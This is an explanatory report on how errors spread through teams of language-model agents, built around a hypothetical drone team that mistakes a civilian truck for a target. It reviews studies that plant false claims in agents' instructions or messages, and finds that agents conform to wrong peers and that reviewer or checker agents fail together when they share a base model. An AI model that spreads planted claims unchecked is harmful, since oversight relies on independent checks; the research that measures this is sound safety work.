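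Every one of these teams included a reviewer or an agent with a similar checking role, but this did not reliably stop the spread, partly because of what the reviewers read. In the LangChain team, the reviewer saw only work that agents had produced earlier in the chain. In the CrewAI team, it responded to the manager and didn't read the other workers' messages directly. A reviewer that looks for contradictions between documents has little chance of finding one when every document is based on the same notice. In a drone team, an agent that only checks whether the orders match the reported position would have the same weakness.

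The researchers' software searched the agents' output for the planted claim and excluded passages that rejected it. This search would miss an agent that relied on the claim without stating it, as Drone 4 did, so measured coverage could be too low for vehicles.

Error counts can also be too high. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-scored a study in which three agents planned a trip and one of them had instructions naming the wrong destination and airport. The original automatic judge had counted some agents' reports of a teammate's error as errors of their own. If Drone 3 writes "Drone 2 calls this truck the target, but the markings do not match", it mentions the false claim without adopting it. Xie and colleagues exclude rejected claims to avoid this mistake.

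### Orders spread further than reports

In a star network, where one hub agent is connected to all the workers, an error spreads to far more agents if it starts in the hub than if it starts in a worker. Xie and colleagues planted the same kind of error in either the hub or one worker. The error reached 100% of the agents in both CrewAI and LangGraph when it started in the hub, but an average of only 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph when it started in a worker.

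Both figures for workers are puzzlingly low, because each of these teams had four agents and a single worker that held the planted claim would already make coverage 25%. The paper doesn't explain this. The seeded worker may often have failed to act on its own instruction or never had a turn, or the researchers may have averaged coverage over time or left the seeded agent out. The published ratios, 6.29 for CrewAI and 10.31 for LangGraph, are therefore uncertain, though the direction of the difference is clear.

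The model with a single β predicts that an error starting at the hub has some advantage, but only a temporary one. If the claim instead starts with Drone 2 in the five-agent star, with β at 0.67 and no recovery, the orchestrator adopts it with probability 0.67 in the first round, and coverage is 33%. Coverage rises to 65% after two rounds and 86% after three. Starting at the worker delays the error by about a round, but most of the team still adopts it.

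A more realistic model gives orders and reports different transmission probabilities. Suppose a drone accepts a claim from an order with probability 0.67, but the orchestrator accepts one from a report with probability only 0.05. A claim that starts with the orchestrator still reaches 74% of the team after one round and 91% after two. A claim that starts with Drone 2 reaches 21% and then 24%, including Drone 2 itself, which is 20% of the team. The 0.05 is invented for illustration, but a gap of this kind would reproduce the pattern in the experiments. Niu and colleagues and Jamshidi both let the strength of influence vary between links.

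A hub's error is likely to spread further than a worker's, because workers carry out what the hub tells them, while the hub combines material from several workers and can leave some of it out. In LangGraph, the supervisor also decides which worker acts next, so a worker's error can affect the others only through the supervisor. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) tested how agents in senior roles use material from subordinates. The senior agents rarely adopted a false procedural fact that the researchers had planted. They more often followed a majority or dropped a limitation stated in the material, as a hub would if it changed "possible target" to "target".

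Hubs also make mistakes of their own. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced naturally occurring errors in three systems that write research reports. It attributed 84.7% of the errors in one system's final reports to the orchestrator, 52.6% in another's and 100% in the third's. Most of the mistakes in the first two systems concerned citations, which have no obvious equivalent on a drone. The results still suggest that designers should treat the orchestrator as a source of errors as well as a place where other agents' errors pass through.

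Drone 2 is a worker, but its mistaken sighting could well have a much higher transmission probability than the experiments' figures for workers imply. The orchestrator in the imagined team is waiting for such a report and has no picture to check it against. A supervisor in an office workflow can ignore a worker's remark about a data source and still finish the job, but an orchestrator that ignores every sighting can't complete a search. Once the orchestrator accepts the report, it passes the claim on as an order, which can spread as far as a mistake made at the hub.

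### Correcting a claim late

The longer a team has built on a false claim, the more work it has to undo to correct it. Xie and colleagues call this *consensus inertia*. In a software project, one false assumption can become part of the design, then the code, then the tests, so that all three agree with one another and conflict with a late correction.

In an experiment with interventions at different times, later interventions came after the agents had already produced more erroneous context. The number of "polluted rounds", which measures this context, was 1.0 for an intervention at step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6.

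These numbers support a narrower claim than the name suggests. The count measures how much bad material existed before the correction, which will almost always rise the longer the team waits. It doesn't measure whether agents resisted the correction or how many rounds they needed to recover. The researchers also targeted different roles, an architect at steps 2 and 6 and a quality-assurance engineer at step 4, so the interventions differed in more than timing.

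In the truck example, someone could correct the error immediately after Drone 2's report by telling the orchestrator to disregard one message. Two rounds later, a correction has to reach five agents, and the orchestrator's context contains several statements that appear to contradict the correction.

Some of the harm is physical, and a count of polluted rounds doesn't measure it. The drones have used battery power to reach the yard and will use more to return. The real target may also have moved in the meantime. If the mission included a strike, a later message could not reverse it.

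A successful correction may not last. The model by Niu and colleagues includes a rate at which agents lose a correction and become open to the false claim again. This could happen in the swarm design by Iannoli and colleagues if the note "not the target" drops out of a drone's full queue while a teammate is still sending the original claim.

### Errors that nobody planted

The most serious limit on the 100% results is that Xie and colleagues placed the false claim in the first agent's own instructions. Developers train language models to follow such instructions, so the agent was likely to accept the claim and repeat it. An agent that misreads a picture has no instruction supporting the mistake, and it may describe the scene differently in the next round. The researchers chose this method so that every run would start from the same error. It suits a study of how topology affects spread, but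 it doesn't estimate how often an ordinary mistake spreads.

Their other tests suggest a lower rate. When they inserted a false claim plainly as a single message, it appeared in the final result in 0% to about 12% of runs for nearly every combination of framework and task. The exception was MetaGPT on mathematics problems, at 46.7%. This measure differs from coverage, because a claim can reach several agents without appearing in the final result, but the contrast with the main experiments is still large.

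A plain false message may fail partly because it looks out of place. In the same tests, claims that resembled an agent's normal work spread far more often. A mistaken sighting resembles normal work without anyone disguising it, because Drone 2's agent writes "target located" in the same format as a correct report.

In Jamshidi's comparison of planted and unplanted errors, the error rate grew by 28% over five rounds when one compromised agent introduced false claims at the start, but shrank by 6% when nobody interfered. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) uses errors that are closer to ordinary slips. Software makes one small edit to existing text, such as changing a name, a date or a quantity. Changing one digit in a drone's reported position would be an equivalent test.

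*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 real failures back from the first visible symptom to the first error, a median distance of five recorded hops. As in the truck example, an agent commonly formed a wrong belief about the task and sent it to another agent, which acted on it. In CaptainAgent, one of the systems covered, 20% of the failures began when the manager gave the group the wrong task.

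How quickly an error surfaces appears to depend on its type. In one collection of logs, invented facts took a median of 5 steps to surface, while misread observations took 8.5. Only ten cases involved a misread observation, so the difference is tentative. If it holds for drones, a misidentified truck would travel further than an invented fact before anyone noticed.

In 90% of the failures in long runs of another system, Magentic-One, the agents had evidence that contradicted the mistake but did not use it. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) examines a single handoff to find out why an error persists when the receiving agent has enough evidence to correct it. Drone 3 could be in that position at the yard if its camera clearly showed an ordinary truck while an order in its context called the truck the target.

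Studies that begin with failed runs leave out mistakes that agents caught early, so they cannot show how likely a mistake is to spread. To measure this in a drone team, researchers would need to record every misidentification, including harmless ones, and count how many other agents adopted each.

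## When does repetition pass for confirmation?

By the end of the first truck mission, three agents have told the orchestrator that the truck is the target, but only Drone 2's agent made the identification. The other two took the claim from the orchestrator's own orders. If the orchestrator treats their messages as three separate identifications, it becomes much more confident in the claim without any new evidence about what the truck is.

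*Double counting* occurs when one measurement reaches a receiver by several routes and the receiver treats each arrival as new evidence. Engineers who combine readings from many sensors knew this problem long before language models, and they also call it *data incest* or *rumour propagation*.

### One sighting, counted three times

Suppose the truck has a 10% chance of being the target before anyone reports on it, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that a drone's agent is four times as likely to report "target" when the truck is the target as when it isn't. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability, each independent "target" report then multiplies the odds by 4.

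| Reports counted | Odds | Chance that the truck is the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| 2 | 16 to 9 | 64% |
| 3 | 64 to 9 | 88% |

The 88% figure is correct if three drones identified the truck independently, but if two of the reports only relay Drone 2's report, the correct figure is still 31%. In that case, a team that relies on the 88% figure and has orders to act above 80% would act on a truck that is probably civilian.

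Several looks by one drone fall between these cases. Bad light can spoil all of them, but each still adds some information. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gives a formula for reports that share a source. If each of three reports is right 80% of the time and their error correlation is 0.3, the formula gives a chance of about 50%.

Loops make double counting worse. *State Estimation* (2026) describes two agents that keep exchanging a single estimate, each combining the other's version with its own as if it were new evidence. The calculated uncertainty shrinks towards zero, even though no data has been added to the original estimate. The five-agent star has such loops, because Drone 2's claim goes to the orchestrator, on to Drone 3 and back to the orchestrator.

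### How sensor networks avoid it

One remedy is to track where each estimate came from and remove the evidence that both sides share. Suppose Drone 3 and the orchestrator have both multiplied their odds by 4 because of Drone 2's report. Multiplying the two factors together gives 16, and dividing by the shared 4 leaves 4. *Distributed Consistent Multi-Robot Semantic Localization and Mapping* (2020) uses this division when robots jointly classify objects.

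The division requires the agents to know what information they share. *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019) describes channel filters, data structures that keep track of this, and notes that exact fusion requires the pedigree of every piece of information an agent has sent or received. *Rumor-robust Decentralized Gaussian Process Learning, Fusion, and Planning* (2020) says this bookkeeping usually takes a lot of computation when moving sensors track moving targets.

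*Covariance intersection*, which Julier and Uhlmann published in 1997, works without knowing the overlap. It needs an error covariance for each estimate, a matrix that describes how far off the estimate may be in each direction. For two position estimates x₁ and x₂ with covariances P₁ and P₂, the combined estimate x and its covariance P are

P⁻¹ = ωP₁⁻¹ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹

x = P(ωP₁⁻¹x₁ + (1 − ω)P₂⁻¹x₂)

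where ω is a weight between 0 and 1. The two weights add up to 1, so combining an estimate with a copy of itself changes nothing. The usual formula for independent estimates gives each a weight of 1, and a copy would halve the variance.

The method can still improve accuracy when the estimates complement each other. Suppose one drone's typical error is 5 metres east–west and 20 metres north–south, and another's is the reverse. With ω set to ½, the combined error is about 7 metres in both directions. That figure doesn't understate the error, however strongly the two drones' errors are correlated, provided that neither drone understates its own.

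*Consensus-based joint target tracking and sensor localization* (2017) describes a generalisation of the original method to other kinds of probability distribution. For the truck, this means averaging the log odds, so three messages that each give 31% combine to 31%. Three independent identifications also combine to 31%, although the correct answer is 88%. Funk, Dagan and colleagues (2023) also say, in *Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation*, that the original method's estimates are often too cautious.

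### What a text message leaves out

Neither remedy works on a message such as "target located at the yard", because it carries no error covariance. An agent could add "90% confident", but that number is useful only if someone has measured how often such statements are right.

The original source of a report is also easily lost. The orchestrator rewrites Drone 2's report as an order, and Drone 3 then reports the target in its own words and under its own name. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) warns that as agents summarise and recirculate reports, their agreement can become easier to see than the common source. In its shared-feed experiment, acceptance of a rumour stayed above 50% even when a judge with access to the original material reviewed the answers.

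Software can't reliably identify a text's source from its wording. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested a standard detector of near-identical text on news articles. The detector linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the 600 rewrites by three language models.

The researchers also tested whether language models count copies as confirmations. Each model judged 80 false claims about invented people after reading either one news report or three reports from different invented outlets. The three reports were either identical or paraphrases of one another. In one version, a note explained that the identical reports were reprints of a single story.

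| Model | One report | Three copies | Three wordings | Three copies with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The percentages are the share of false claims that each model accepted. The number of apparent sources strongly affected how many claims the two small models accepted. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. Both models accepted fewer claims after ten copies than after three.

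When three drones describe the same truck in different words, the situation most resembles the "three wordings" condition, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every false claim. The model rejected the copies when a note identified their common source, but a drone team has no such note unless its software records where each claim came from.

Some newer models can account for overlap between reports when the prompt describes it. Shao and colleagues gave models six reports from two sources and stated how reliable and how dependent the reports were. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the correct probability in nearly every case. When the three reports from a source were fully dependent, they should have counted as one, but Claude Haiku 5.5 and two open-weight models gave them as much weight as 2.9 to 5.5 reports.

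Newer models' choices do not always depend on whether supporting reports rest on independent evidence. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, measured how much this independence affected a model's choice between conflicting claims. It shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 70.2 percentage points and GPT-6 Sol's by only 0.7. GPT-6 Sol's choices depended instead on the sources' past records and the timing of the reported events, neither of which would reveal that several drones were repeating one sighting.

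### When following the others is reasonable

Double counting is a mistake by the receiver. But in 1992, Banerjee, and separately Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, showed that a group can settle on a wrong answer even if every member reasons correctly. Economists call this an *information cascade*, which, unlike an error cascade, can also lead the group to the right answer.

*Social Learning of Ranking* (2026) sets out the steps, applied here to the truck. Suppose the truck is equally likely to be the target or a civilian vehicle, and each drone is right 80% of the time when judging only from its own images. The drones report in turn, and each agent sees the earlier conclusions but not the images behind them.

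1. Drone 2's look suggests the target, and its agent says so.
2. Drone 3's look also suggests the target, so its agent agrees. Had the look suggested a civilian truck, the evidence would have been balanced and the agent would have gone by its own look.
3. Drone 4's look suggests a civilian truck. Its agent weighs two looks against one, calculates an 80% chance that the truck is the target, and reports the target.
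4. Drone 1's agent can work out that Drone 4 would have reported the target whatever it saw. It learns nothing from that report, so it also follows the first two.

From then on, no agent's own look affects what it reports. According to *Steering the Herd* (2025), an agent's own evidence stops mattering when the probability based on earlier reports rises above the accuracy of a single look, or falls below 1 minus that accuracy. Here the first two reports raise the probability to 94%, and a single look is 80% accurate.

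The loss grows with the length of the sequence. With fifteen drones, the last agent is wrong about 6% of the time, whereas a majority vote of all fifteen private looks would be wrong 0.4% of the time. With five drones, the figures are about 7% and 6%. For a small team, double counting is therefore a greater risk than this loss, for example if the orchestrator counts the reports from Drones 4 and 1 as two more identifications.

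Two of the argument's assumptions fit drones that exchange short text reports. The agents see each other's conclusions but not the images behind them, and a report of "target" or "not target" is too coarse to express doubt. If Drone 4's agent instead wrote "my own view suggests a civilian truck", the others could take its evidence into account.

Other assumptions fit less well. Drones that report at the same moment can't base their reports on one another's. Each agent in the argument gets only one look, but a drone can fly closer and take another. The looks are also assumed to be independent, which is doubtful if all the agents run on the same base model.

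It also assumes that agents give their own evidence the correct weight. People usually give it too much, according to a 2010 meta-study by Weizsäcker that *Learning Through Imitation* (2026) cites. This makes the individual's own decisions somewhat worse, but it keeps private evidence available to others.

Language models may err in the other direction. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, had 13 models recommend unfamiliar songs from their titles and lyrics. In some groups, each agent saw how many recommendations every song had already received. Seeing these counts shifted the groups' choices away from those of independent agents about nine times as much as in an earlier experiment with people, or four times as much when the list was also sorted by popularity. Reasoning models followed the crowd less, and GPT-5 came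 close to the human figure. The ratios are rough because the human experiment used different songs and a different task. Song recommendations also have no correct answer, so the experiment doesn't test whether agents would abandon one to follow the crowd.

### Do models abandon correct answers?

In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) asked 23 open-weight models questions that have correct answers. Each model first answered alone. When a model answered correctly, the researchers asked it again, adding that other models had given a particular wrong answer. The table shows how often the models switched to the wrong answer.

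| Peers | MMLU (general knowledge) | GPQA (graduate-level science) | SimpleQA (factual recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Wrong majority, one correct peer | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four wrong peers | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |

Some of the correct first answers were lucky guesses, which a model might abandon easily. Hussain and Nielbo therefore looked separately at answers that a model had kept against one wrong peer. Against four wrong peers, models still abandoned 14.7% of these answers on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA.

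Four peers had less effect than four independent influences would have. Under the propagation model's multiplication rule, a rate of 11.2% for one peer implies about 38% for four, but the measured rate was 22.8%. The models may partly discount repetition, or some answers may be much easier to overturn than others. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that agreeing messages have less effect together than the sum of their separate effects, and that models more often adopt a wrong answer they already find plausible. Agents may therefore be more likely to accept a peer's false identification when a civilian truck looks like the target.

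Wrong peers were less persuasive when they claimed to be certain. The rate at which agents followed them on MMLU fell to 18.6%, whereas it rose to 24.9% when the peers gave a one-line reason. Jamshidi's model of spreading errors instead assumes that agents are more likely to adopt a claim when its source is more confident.

The choice of model matters more than any of these details. With four wrong peers, the rate on MMLU ranged from 1.8% for one model to 83.7% for another, and the number of parameters didn't predict it. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), the share of agents that conformed to a majority ranged from 8% to 90% across four models.

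Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, found lower rates when they tested 12 open-weight models on nine tasks with seven peers giving the wrong answer. The models switched to that answer 13.3% of the time on average, and 16.7% when the prompt described the peers as members of the model's own group. One correct peer from that group made no significant difference, although one correct peer did reduce switching in Hussain and Nielbo's experiment.

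Both experiments used scripted peers, which may exaggerate the effect. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) re-ran an earlier study of herding in which a single agent read a tally of other agents' supposed choices. When the agents held a real discussion instead, the effect shrank considerably, and in some versions it vanished. Drone messages may be more like the tally than the discussion, though, since an agent that receives "target in view" from two teammates gets only their conclusions.

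Hussain and Nielbo found that models gave in to their peers most often when they could not check the answer. The orchestrator cannot check when it has no picture of the truck, while Drone 3 can look at the truck directly. Instructions to resist pressure were a poor substitute for a check because they also made models reject correct answers from peers. With the strongest published method, models kept 7.9 percentage points more of their correct MMLU answers but accepted 15.3 points fewer corrections.

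Reasoning through the question before answering was the only thing that improved both figures, and it did so only in subjects, such as mathematics, where the models could work out the answer themselves. The nearest equivalent for Drone 3's agent would be to describe the truck from its own camera before reading what the others call it.

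## Do agents on the same base model make the same mistakes?

If Drone 3's agent describes the truck before reading any other agent's report, errors in those reports can't affect its description. But the description is still a weak check on Drone 2's report if both agents run on a base model that confuses this kind of truck with the target. How much a second description helps depends on how often the two agents are wrong about the same vehicles.

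*Error correlation*, written ρ, measures how much two agents' mistakes overlap. Researchers give two agents the same cases, record a 1 for each wrong answer and a 0 for each right one, and calculate the correlation between the two lists. ρ is 1 if the agents fail on exactly the same cases and 0 if their errors coincide only as often as expected by chance.

Suppose two agents each misidentify 10 vehicles in every 100. If their errors are unrelated, both will misidentify the same vehicle about once in 100. If ρ is 0.40, this will happen four or five times, and if ρ is 0.68, about seven times.

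### How many independent agents a team is worth

Averaging several estimates helps because errors in different directions cancel out. Correlated errors cancel less. Suppose the errors of N agents all have the same variance V (a measure of their typical size), and every pair of agents has the same correlation ρ. The variance of the team's average error is then

V × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

For independent agents, this variance would be V divided by the number of agents. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of independent agents*:

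N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

| Error correlation | 5 agents | 10 agents | 40 agents | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 40 | none |
| 0.40 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.68 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If ρ is the correlation between any two agents' errors, a team is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent agents, however large it is. When ρ is 0.68, five agents are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones, and adding another 35 makes almost no difference.

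The formula leaves out constant errors. If every agent overestimates every distance by 10 metres, ρ is unaffected, and averaging over more agents will not reduce the error. A single ρ is also a simplification. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), a mathematical study of agent teams, uses one for convenience but notes that the real correlation can depend on the mix of agents and the format of their messages.

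### Copies of one model compared with different models

The correlations of 0.68 and 0.40 used above come from *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), which tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on questions with two possible answers. Two runs of the same model can give different answers because software picks each word partly at random from the probabilities the model calculates. Their errors still had an average correlation of 0.68, ranging from 0.59 for Llama 3.1 to 0.83 for Mistral. For runs of different models, the average was 0.40. Each run was separate, so messages between agents can't explain either figure.

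The researchers also put agents in a simulated prediction market, where agents took turns betting on the answer they thought was right and the price combined their bets. Ten Llama agents had an error correlation of about 0.70, which makes them equivalent to 1.4 independent agents. Some of that correlation may come from copying, because each agent saw the price set by earlier bets.

The market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one agent alone, a difference well within the experiment's uncertainty. In markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents, accuracy stayed between 66.0% and 69.6%, and the effective number of agents between 1.41 and 1.48.

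In estimation tasks, too, errors are more strongly correlated between copies of one model than between different models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) used Fermi questions, which ask for a rough estimate of an unfamiliar quantity. Errors in two answers from the same small model had a correlation of 0.906, so 30 agents were equivalent to only 1.10 independent agents. The correlation between different models was 0.591. In the least correlated of the paper's four data sets, the correlation was 0.733 for the same model and 0.368 for different models.

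### How training makes answers more alike

After a model learns to predict text, developers usually train it further on example answers. Many then add *preference training*, which uses pairs of answers and makes the model more likely to produce the one raters preferred. Begin and colleagues compared versions of models saved before and after this step.

| Model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
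|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 (8B) | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3 (70B) | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Princeton's Llama 3 (8B) | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

Preference training concentrates a model's probability on fewer answers, so separate runs agree more often. The large jump in the last row is less informative than it looks, because a model that is right 54.3% of the time on two-choice questions is mostly guessing, and guesses hardly correlate.

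Preference training also changes how often each agent fails, so two agents can fail together less often even when their errors become more correlated. For the smaller Tulu model, the figures imply that two copies were both wrong on about 25% of questions before preference training and 29% after it. For the larger model, the rate fell from about 20% to 18%, because the gain in accuracy outweighed the rise in correlation. A drone team's designer would therefore need both the error rate and the correlation to compare two models.

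### Changing temperatures, roles and models

Begin and colleagues tried several ways to make a team of ten more varied. The *temperature* setting controls how randomly a model chooses words.

| Team | Error correlation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten identical Llama agents | 0.60 | 70.4% |
| Agents at different temperatures | 0.45 | 66.0% |
| Agents with different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert | 0.44 | 73.2% |

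The accuracy figures are too uncertain to show that roles made the team better, but roles lowered the correlation without an apparent cost.

Raising every agent's temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 reduced the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 and barely changed accuracy. At 1.5, the correlation fell to 0.21, but accuracy dropped to 61.9%. Randomness makes copies disagree without giving any of them new information. If a model's most likely answer is that the truck is the target, that will still be the most common answer across many random draws.

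Begin and colleagues report that mixing models was the most effective change. They estimate that ten agents divided between Llama and Qwen2.5 are worth about 2.2 or 2.3 independent ones. This may be too high, because a team with five agents on each model still contains 20 pairs that share a model. If the average correlations from the separate runs are used for all 45 pairs, the team is worth about 1.9 independent agents. A designer would also have to consider whether a mixed team performs its mission as well as a single-model team.

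All these results come from a workshop paper that mostly tested small models from 2024, and none with more than 70 billion parameters. Its questions came from TruthfulQA, which is designed to elicit common misconceptions, and models trained on similar text may well share these. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) found much stronger correlations on TruthfulQA and trivia questions than on three tests of knowledge and reasoning. The correlations were often even stronger when agents worked in a chain or debated, so messages between agents can add to any correlation that a shared model causes.

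### Different models can choose the same wrong answer

If Drone 2's agent calls a vehicle a tank and Drone 3's calls it a bus, the orchestrator can tell that at least one of them is wrong, but it gets no such warning if both make the same mistake. Two-choice questions can't show whether agents tend to make the same mistake or different ones, because two agents that are both wrong always give the same answer.

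Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared pairs of models on questions with several possible wrong answers. They took results from two public leaderboards, covering 349 and 71 models, and looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
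| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

These percentages are not values of ρ. They show how alike two models' mistakes are, but not how often the models are wrong together.

Models from the same developer matched more often, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. On Hugging Face, a shared architecture (the design of the neural network) added 7.6 points. But *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found no clear difference between same-family pairs and other pairs, so the effect of family may depend on the task.

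More accurate models chose the same wrong answers more often. On Helm, the researchers' statistical model gives a rate of about 60% for two models of average accuracy from different developers, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. The mistakes that better models still make may be concentrated on questions with one especially tempting wrong answer. Errors in the answer key would produce the same pattern, because two good models would agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong.

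Readers can't reliably tell which models are alike from the developers' names. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Outsiders cannot make even this comparison for Fury, because Scout AI has not disclosed which models it uses.

### When the world makes forecasters wrong together

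A forecasting experiment found even higher correlations between models from different developers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Spiro estimates that the three models are equivalent to about 1.3 independent forecasters, though the formula above gives 1.2.

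This measure counts some bad luck as a shared mistake. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. If an event's true probability is 60%, two perfect forecasters will both forecast 60%. Both will have an error of −0.4 if the event happens and 0.6 if it doesn't. Their errors correlate perfectly although neither made a mistake.

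Some of the error was probably real, since all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Calculating a correlation removes each model's average error, so this overestimation is additional evidence that the models fail in similar ways.

Agents can also make the same mistakes because they rely on the same evidence. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) had agents on three different models judge how prediction-market questions had turned out. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, often because the material retrieved for them was ambiguous, incomplete or misleading. Drones' agents would face the same problem if they all worked from one vague description of the target.

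### Hard cases or shared weaknesses?

Two agents with nothing in common can still get the same cases wrong because some cases are hard for any agent. Suppose there are 100 vehicles, 80 in clear view and 20 in deep shadow. Two agents each misidentify 2 of the vehicles in clear view and 8 of those in shadow, and their errors are unrelated within each group. On average, the agents will have 3.25 misidentified vehicles in common, compared with 1 if their errors were unrelated across all 100 vehicles. The correlation between their errors is 0.25, entirely because of the shadow.

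Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue on these grounds that any claim of excessive agreement depends on the choice of baseline. They reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards as Kim and colleagues. (Nikhil Garg worked on both papers.) When they accounted only for each model's accuracy, strong correlations remained. When they also estimated each question's difficulty, the correlations shrank greatly, and some became slightly negative.

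The second baseline can understate correlation because the researchers had to infer difficulty from the models' answers. If every model in the sample shares a weakness, the questions that expose it just look hard. Jo and colleagues found that OpenAI's models appeared uncorrelated when the analysis included only those models. Adding other developers' models made it clearer which questions were hard only for OpenAI's, and the measured correlation among OpenAI's models rose.

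Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. A finding of no excess correlation therefore depends on the choice of baseline as much as a finding of excess correlation does.

In the Hugging Face data, some shared weakness remains after this test. When Jo and colleagues allowed models to have two separate abilities instead of one, the models fell into two clusters. Skill in particular subjects did not explain the clusters, which seemed to follow the models' origins, such as a shared contributor or model family. The evidence for Helm is inconclusive.

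Difficulty can also explain much of the overlap in errors between copies of one model. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), copies of a model tried to interpret the same teammate in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Based on the model's accuracy and how much the teammates varied in how hard they were to read, one would expect 3.8 to 11.2 times as many joint errors as if the copies erred independently.

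The difficulty of the questions could explain much of the 0.40 correlation that Begin and colleagues found between different models, since all the models faced the same hard questions. It explains less well why copies of one model reached 0.68 on those questions. Some of the difference must come from the model itself, including its tendency to repeat its own answers.

The right remedy for a shared error in a drone team depends on its cause. If the truck is in deep shadow, replacing Drone 3's base model won't help, but moving the drone might. If the shared base model misidentifies trucks of this type in any light, a different model might help and moving the drone probably won't.

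### Three checkers that fail together

Whatever the cause, errors that coincide undermine a team's checks. Suppose a team acts on a sighting only if three checkers all approve it, and each checker wrongly approves 10% of false sightings. If the checkers are independent, a false sighting gets past all three with probability

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

which is once in 1,000.

Now suppose that a fifth of each checker's failures have a cause that affects all three at once. The shared cause accounts for 2% of false sightings. In the other 98%, each checker must fail separately with probability 0.08 / 0.98, or about 8.2%, to keep its overall rate at 10%. The chance that all three fail is then

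0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³ ≈ 0.0205

or about once in 49. The check is twenty times weaker, although each checker is exactly as accurate as before.

Adding more checkers would barely help, because even a hundred would all fail in the 2% of cases with the shared cause. The error correlation in this example is only about 0.18. Begin and colleagues measured much higher overall averages across their four models, 0.68 for copies of one model and 0.40 for different models.

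### Programs written separately

Engineers have tried to get independent checks by having several teams write the same program and using the majority output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work and accepted a version only after it had passed 200 tests.

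They then ran every version on one million random inputs, and 23 versions succeeded on more than 99.9% of them. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if the versions failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight versions failed.

The shared faults came from subtle points of geometry and arithmetic. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives different results in borderline cases because of rounding. Others checked whether three points lay on a line but forgot one of the two possible arrangements. The faults appeared in programs from both universities.

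Knight and Leveson measured how often programs failed together without adjusting for some inputs being harder than others. They argued that when a system is in operation, "it does not matter why programs fail on the same input". This is the right standard for estimating the risk to a drone team, but a designer who wants to reduce the risk must also find the cause.

Some supporters of the method disputed the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered them. The original paper drew cautious conclusions from a test of one small program. It concluded that a system built from several versions may be less reliable than predicted by calculations that assume independent failures, but it did not conclude that writing several versions is useless.

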